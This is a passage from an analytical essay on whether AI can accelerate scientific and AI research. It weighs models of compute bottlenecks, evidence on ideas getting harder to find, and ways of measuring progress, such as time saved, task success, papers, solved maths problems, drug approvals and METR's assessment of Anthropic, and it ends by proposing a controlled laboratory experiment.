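*K* is compute, *L* is the amount of thinking, and both equal 1 today. ρ has the same role as Jones's θ. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, unlimited thinking leads to a ceiling of 2^(1/|ρ|). Money can't move between the inputs here, so the exponent lacks the extra 1 in Jones's formula.

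| ρ | Highest possible pace compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no ceiling |

A small change in ρ near zero thus has an enormous effect. The research organisation Epoch argued that compute would soon stop such an explosion, citing a value of about −0.4 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for various industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, but he thinks the value for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons:

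- Studies of factories usually compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
- Those studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.
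- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.
- Given time, people find methods that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but its managers can reorganise it.

He also rejects low values of ρ because they imply ceilings, such as a factor of 6, that he finds implausibly low. This last argument is weaker, since the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is. Overall, he estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year.

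A commenter on Davidson's post found a problem that affects both sides. The formula assumes that compute and thinking are in balance today. In a hypothetical world with today's chips, the only researcher is Bob, who is slow. If Bob set both inputs to 1 and used ρ = −0.4, he would conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues could make his field only a few times faster. Today's laboratories are much further ahead of Bob than that. The ceiling therefore depends on which input is scarcer now, as well as on ρ. Jones partly avoids this problem by starting from what researchers actually spend.

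Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, the two are easy to substitute.

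Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Since θ = 1 − 1/σ, values of σ below 1 mean bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which would mean no ceiling. But the largest models grew, so an experiment close to their size needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they found σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that extra thinking is almost useless without extra experiments.

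The data aren't good enough to choose between these results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate is especially shaky. Davidson also argues against that estimate, pointing out that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest models fell a lot.

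Some forecasters assume no ceiling from the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines thinking with physical inputs in a Cobb–Douglas formula, which corresponds to θ = 0:

research effort = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3,

where *C* is cognitive labour and *P* covers physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from the labour share of US research spending, although many researchers are paid for physical work too. With *P* fixed, ten times as much thinking gives five times the effort, and a million times as much gives about 16,000 times. If we keep the same spending shares but set θ to −1, effort can never rise above 3.3 times its present level. Neither value has good evidence behind it when thinking grows by a factor of a million.

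### Do ideas get harder to find?

Jones's speed-ups are all immediate effects of an improvement in AI. The later effects depend on φ. If φ is below 1, a field needs more and more research effort to keep improving by the same percentage each year, so a single jump in effort speeds up growth only temporarily.

Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found this pattern in every field they examined. Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they found that keeping this up takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. Their data end in 2014, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, and φ is about 0.8.

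Suppose AI made chip research ten times as productive overnight, research effort then stopped growing, and physical limits never mattered. The number of transistors on a chip would at first double about every ten weeks. Progress would slow as ideas got harder to find, returning to its old pace after about 13 years. By then the field would have made about 34 years' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with 130 years' worth if the tenfold speed-up had lasted.

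Teresa Fort and colleagues dispute the general claim. They used more than four decades of data on American firms and found that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and turn ideas into growth about as well. Growth has slowed because of trends that affect all firms, whether or not they innovate.

The two groups measure different things. Fort and colleagues' data include patents, and a new patent may improve a product less than an old one did. Slow economic growth can't explain Bloom and colleagues' result for Moore's law, because they measured progress on the chips themselves. Ideas probably do get harder to find within a single line of technology, but this probably explains less of the slowdown in the wider economy than they thought.

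AI might also change φ. In an April 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones attributed part of the growing difficulty of research to the "burden of knowledge", meaning that each person can master a smaller share of knowledge as it accumulates. Researchers who move away from their own field tend to produce less influential work, and this effect has grown since the 1970s. The burden may be much smaller for a model trained on the literature of every field.

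Progress in AI research speeds up or fades depending on how quickly tools improve and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model similar to Jones's, in which better AI takes over more research tasks and gets more work out of the same chips. In this model, with a fixed number of chips and people, progress accelerates by itself only if both happen fast enough.

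He estimated how quickly AI takes over tasks from the length of software task that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs. He calculated that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that people still do, which is easily fast enough for the process to sustain itself. The margin for efficiency is much smaller. Each doubling of all past research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the process needs a factor of 2.

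When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating this figure as a probability. His θ, about −0.6, comes mostly from studies of other parts of the economy, and he counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, acceleration is less likely than his simulations suggest.

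### From discoveries to the economy

A discovery raises living standards only when people use it, and an economy has bottlenecks of its own. Benjamin Jones calls this the double bottleneck. Even if AI makes some fields advance ten times as fast, the slower fields will have more influence on overall growth. Similarly, a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia. A tenfold increase in economic growth would therefore require AI to speed up most kinds of research.

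Charles Jones of Stanford University, one of Bloom's co-authors, and Tonetti applied this reasoning to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). At individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. The economy has therefore gained by handing tasks to machines, but the tasks people still do limit its growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that large gains won't come until machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

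The modest growth forecast in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) allows for AI's abilities to keep growing very fast. Forecasts vary a great deal with the assumed speed of automation. Coey, Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, but in its fastest scenario growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30% a year by then, mainly because it predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

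Other barriers have little to do with tasks. EIG lists several possible causes of the slowdown that Fort and colleagues found. Ideas now spread more slowly from leading companies to the rest, the labour force has grown more slowly since the 1970s, and large companies with political connections may protect themselves from competitors. If these are the main causes, millions of AI researchers could produce many ideas that most companies never adopt. AI could help with some of this, for instance by explaining a new production method to a small firm, but it can't easily make the firm's managers want to adopt it.

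Even a modest speed-up would matter over a long time. Jones notes that productivity growth of 1.8% a year has been enough to transform living standards since the nineteenth century. Multiplying that rate by 1.44, his result for AI that does half of today's machine tasks perfectly, would give 2.6%. After 150 years, people would be nearly 50 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. This assumes the higher rate lasts, which would require continuing to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

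## How to measure whether AI is speeding up science

Benjamin Jones's formulas calculate how much AI would speed up a whole field from the share of research that AI can take over. But hardly anyone has measured that share, and his value of θ comes from comparing teams of people. Researchers have measured many other things, such as the hours scientists save and the papers they publish. The figures that are quickest to collect tend to be the worst measures of real progress. Drug approvals are a much better measure, but they may come more than ten years after the discovery.

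### Hours saved

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech carried out the study and published it in September. The survey's 637 respondents worked in the United States and Britain, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). They reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

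If AI saves a researcher 7 hours in a 45-hour week, the same work takes 38 hours, which is about 1.18 times as fast. Science as a whole would speed up that much only if AI saved the same share of time at every step. If AI shortens writing that is done while the project waits for mice to grow, the project doesn't finish any sooner.

Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. And 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

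A growing backlog doesn't show whether research is going faster. We'd expect one whenever ideas become easier to produce but not easier to test. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas and test 10 of them, and now has 200 and tests the best 10. Its backlog has grown from 10 to 190, but its experiments have probably become more productive. If it can't tell which ideas are best, the extra 180 are worth very little. The survey also had no comparison group, so we don't know how many bottlenecks would have moved without AI.

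Checking AI outputs uses up part of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the 7-hour average doesn't already allow for this, someone in the second group who saves that much gains about 5 hours or less. Researchers may also leave some outputs unchecked. In the small study *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), teams logged 33 interactions with AI but recorded what they did with the output in only 6 cases. One team said it had no time to take in the results and make informed decisions about them.

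The survey's sample is another weakness, because Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Nearly half of the respondents used AI every day. The 15 million interactions are also less evidence about science than they sound. Axios reported in *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026) that Google found 86% of Gemini conversations had nothing to do with work. Codreanu and colleagues used classifiers to pick out the scientific ones.

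People are also bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts two trials with programmers. In one, programmers using GitHub's Copilot finished a set task in 56% less time. In the other, experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people's ability to estimate the savings may not have. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran the second trial. In May, it concluded that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately (METR, 2026).

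Lijo argues for comparing two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until somebody uses the result, rather than just timing tasks. He proposes calculating how large the loss from an undetected mistake would have to be to cancel out the tool's benefit. If AI saves a scientist 7 hours a week but lets one extra mistake through every four weeks, it saves time overall only if that mistake wastes less than 28 hours. A mistake that spoils a three-week cell experiment could easily waste more.

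Usage logs record how scientists use AI without relying on anyone's memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They could also have checked answers by reading them carefully or testing them in the laboratory, but the logs wouldn't show this.

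Logs of chatbot use don't measure how much scientific work AI automates. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that developing ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 7% of scientific requests to ChatGPT last summer, while data analysis and modelling made up 42% of scientists' interactions with Gemini. These percentages count a request to fix one sentence the same as a request that replaces a week of analysis. They also leave out the work scientists do without AI, which would limit the speed-up.

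### Tasks completed

Counting completed tasks is better than counting hours, because a task counts only if the result seems good enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

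The time this saves depends heavily on how long checking takes. Suppose an agent attempts every three-hour task, and a person spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. At March's success rate, each task takes the person 2.8 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.07. At October's rate, it takes 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.42. Doubling the success rate therefore increased the time saved about fivefold.

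OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents, so the trend in the success rate is hard to interpret. The success rate understates the agents' improvement if researchers trust them with harder tasks each month, and overstates it if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents. A fixed set of tasks would avoid both problems, although agents would eventually complete every task and someone would have to write harder ones.

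OpenAI's earlier figures had further gaps. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts published in September excluded uncertain outcomes, and that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments each in August than in any month since January 2025, but they also had more compute. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work. OpenAI itself wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

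Lines of code are a worse measure than tasks. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and then becomes instantaneous. If each project still needs the same amount of code, the team can finish twice as many projects and should write at most twice as much code. A commenter made this argument in a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. If a company's code output rises much more than that, some of the extra code probably tests ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before. Those tests have some value, but less per line of code.

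### Papers and citations

The largest study of AI's effect on scientific papers appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans used a language model to search about 41 million natural science papers for signs that the researchers had used AI, and found them in almost 310,000. According to Physics World, scientists who adopt AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. In physics, AI users average 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for other researchers.

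These are differences between scientists, so they don't show how AI affected any of them. Scientists with large groups, good data and plenty of money are more likely to adopt a new method, and they would publish more than others even without it. The study also covers papers from 1980 onwards, and for most of that time "AI" meant specialised machine learning, so we can't learn much from it about language models, let alone agents.

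The same study found that AI may have a downside for science as a whole. When Hao and colleagues compared equal numbers of papers with and without AI, the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other. This is probably because AI works best where data are already plentiful, so it draws researchers to the same subjects. The pattern resembles the streetlight effect in Station's agents, but across whole fields.

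A 5% narrowing is small and isn't necessarily bad, since researchers also narrow their field when they abandon dead ends. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This method doesn't show whether the neglected topics were more valuable than the popular ones.

Paper counts are also becoming a worse measure of scientific progress as AI makes papers easier to write. If scientists use the time they save to split the same findings into more papers, they raise the count without adding knowledge. Knowledge can also grow with little change in the count, as when AlphaFold's adopters submitted many more protein structures but published hardly any more papers.

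### The materials study that MIT disowned

A company's own records could be much better evidence, particularly if the company chose at random who got an AI tool first. In November 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper by MIT economics doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described a large American company that had introduced a materials-design tool to 1,018 scientists in randomly chosen groups. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

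People cited the paper as rare causal evidence that AI speeds up discovery in a real company, with effects that reach its products. They also cited its claim that the best scientists almost doubled their output because they could recognise the tool's promising suggestions, while the weakest third gained little. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, linked to the paper in its introduction. Acemoglu and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, had both praised the paper.

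In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site hosting it and the journal considering it. The university gave no details, citing privacy rules, but said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor had raised concerns with MIT after a computer scientist questioned the work.

So nobody should use those figures, even as a rough guide. They probably appealed to people partly because they looked sensible. The gains shrank at each step towards a product, as one would expect if testing and manufacturing were bottlenecks. Both claims could still be true, but they need other evidence, and few companies publish records this detailed.

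### Open problems solved

Mathematics has a more direct measure, because mathematicians keep lists of open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, so the annual rate was 16 times the record and at least 70 times the 1992 to 2025 average.

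The increase is far too large to be due to chance, and it isn't limited to problems that a lucky counterexample can settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Still, mathematics as a whole isn't progressing 70 times as fast. Counting mentions favours old and famous problems, and AI companies have good reason to aim at those. It also gives equal weight to a problem that opens up a new area and one that merely has a memorable name. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead asks language models which of two problems is more important. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a smaller collection that mathematicians sorted into levels of significance. If all three rankings showed a similar jump, the choice of ranking would matter less.

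OpenAI's October 6 release covered 372 problems, including 90 of the top 500 on ProofAtlas' list, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Within days it withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

They also give the number of attempts, which was missing from OpenAI's announcement of ten solutions in August. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved around 6% of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in compute. A 6% success rate means about 17 attempts per full solution, which would cost $1,700 to $17,000 if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.

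The date a problem is marked as solved can also mislead. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that some had been solved years earlier and that people had only just found or verified the solutions. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it should count as a literature search.

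The rate also may not last. At this pace, the remaining 68 problems on djbinder's list would run out in about 13 months. Anyone can invent new open problems, but Tao (2026) argues that almost all of them would teach mathematicians nothing, and he thinks good problems could become scarce.

A solved problem may also take a long time to affect anything else. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to come once people understand the ideas in the papers, so one useful measure would be how often other researchers use those ideas in new work.

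### Approved drugs

New treatments are closer to what people want from science, but counting them is a slow way to detect a change. The United States approves about 50 new drugs a year, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 7. Suppose AI raises the true rate by 20%, to 60 a year. Comparing five years before the change with five years after gives 250 approvals against 300. The random error in the difference is about

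√(250 + 300) ≈ 23,

so the increase of 50 would only just stand out.

Drug development adds a much longer delay. If AI began improving the choice of drug targets in 2026 and each drug took 12 years to reach patients, the extra approvals would start in 2038. The evidence wouldn't be clear until about 2043.

Even then, the count would mix AI's effect with changes in regulation and funding, and it would treat a cure for a common cancer the same as a slightly better version of an existing pill. Years of healthy life gained would be a better measure of a drug's value, but they take even longer to observe. Phase 2 success rates are available sooner and at least show whether companies are choosing better drugs, as long as nobody lowers the standard for passing.

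### AI research, the best-measured field

AI research avoids most of this delay because its main product is a model, and developers can test a new model within days on the same benchmarks as the last one. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing.

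METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) to show how much the estimate depends on the analysis.

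| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). AI would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 under the main estimate, or about 1.3 under the estimate of 1.4.

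Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR took no payment and was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so its conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own claim. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement about data that METR found open to several interpretations.

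Anthropic's own reports show how much can depend on wording. In August it told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had passed that mark, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

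Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It also omitted that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for and to test. Progress on vaguer work could be slower. Progress on both kinds of work may also become harder to measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that tests are having trouble keeping up.

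Such estimates over the next year or two could help settle the argument about compute bottlenecks. In Davidson's formula, if compute is fixed and ρ is −1, unlimited thinking can at most double the pace of research. If the pace at Anthropic rose to three or four times the old rate while compute grew no faster than before, a ρ as low as −1 would be very hard to defend. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

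### An experiment that varies the model and the laboratory budget

None of these measures shows what better thinking would achieve in an otherwise unchanged laboratory, because models, budgets and staff all change at the same time. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply in an automated laboratory, with an experiment of the kind Jones suggested.

The organisers would choose ten problems that robots can work on and whose answers nobody has published, such as finding the cheapest recipe for a protein that no one has yet optimised. They would fix the measure of success for each problem in advance. Four AI models, from a weak one to the strongest available, would each attempt every problem with budgets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 laboratory experiments. All the models would have the same tools, the same number of rounds and as much inference compute as they could use. The people who retested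 the best recipes wouldn't know which model had found them.

Each problem would take 17,600 experiments. At $39 per experiment, Ginkgo's lowest price, that comes to about $690,000 per problem, or $6.9 million for all ten. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used tokens worth about as much.

The first comparison gives different models the same budget. A model's strength has no natural unit, so the most useful result would be the number of experiments each model needs to reach the same target. The invented numbers below show three possible patterns.

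| Pattern | Weakest model | Second | Third | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking keeps replacing experiments | 3,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| The gains stop | 3,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 780 |
| The model hardly matters | 3,000 | 2,900 | 3,100 | 3,000 |

If the number kept falling by a similar factor with each better model, returns to intelligence would be high, and the field could speed up a lot without more robots. If it stopped falling at about 800, further progress would depend on cheaper or faster experiments, and θ would be well below zero. If it never fell, the missing knowledge would have to come from experiments, and a better model trained on the same literature probably wouldn't help.

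The other comparison fixes the model and varies the budget. Results will probably improve by a similar amount each time the budget triples, as the law of logarithmic returns predicts. If they improve more for the strong model than for the weak one, better thinking makes each experiment more valuable, and a laboratory that buys a better model should also buy more robots. If the weak model catches up as the budget grows, the strong model only reduces the number of experiments needed, and a laboratory could get the same results by paying for more experiments with the weak one.

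If extra experiments helped none of the models, the recipes might already be as good as they can get, or the models might not be using the experimental results. Runs with shuffled results would show which explanation is right. A run with Bayesian optimisation would provide a baseline, which GPT-5's protein recipes were not compared against.

The models need to differ a lot. In Davidson's formula with a fixed laboratory, more thinking has these effects:

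| ρ | Ten times as much thinking | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times the pace | 10 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

A tenfold range would be enough to tell −1 from 0, but noise could easily hide the difference between −0.2 and 0, which determines whether there is a ceiling. Including models from two or three years ago would widen the range at almost no cost.

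Fixing the budget in dollars would be better than fixing the number of experiments, because a model that invented a cheaper test could then run more of them. The results would then include the kind of substitution that Jones's ceilings leave out.

Experiments on recipes that robots can test in a day may be a poor guide to research on diseases that develop over decades. Drug companies could run a slower experiment, randomly choosing which early projects get the stronger model and following both groups to the end of Phase 2. This could take years, since the drug rentosertib took five to get from the start of the project to the end of Phase 2a. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the usual 29% success rate, the companies would need about 40 drugs in each group to reach Phase 2. Few companies have that many, so several would have to take part.
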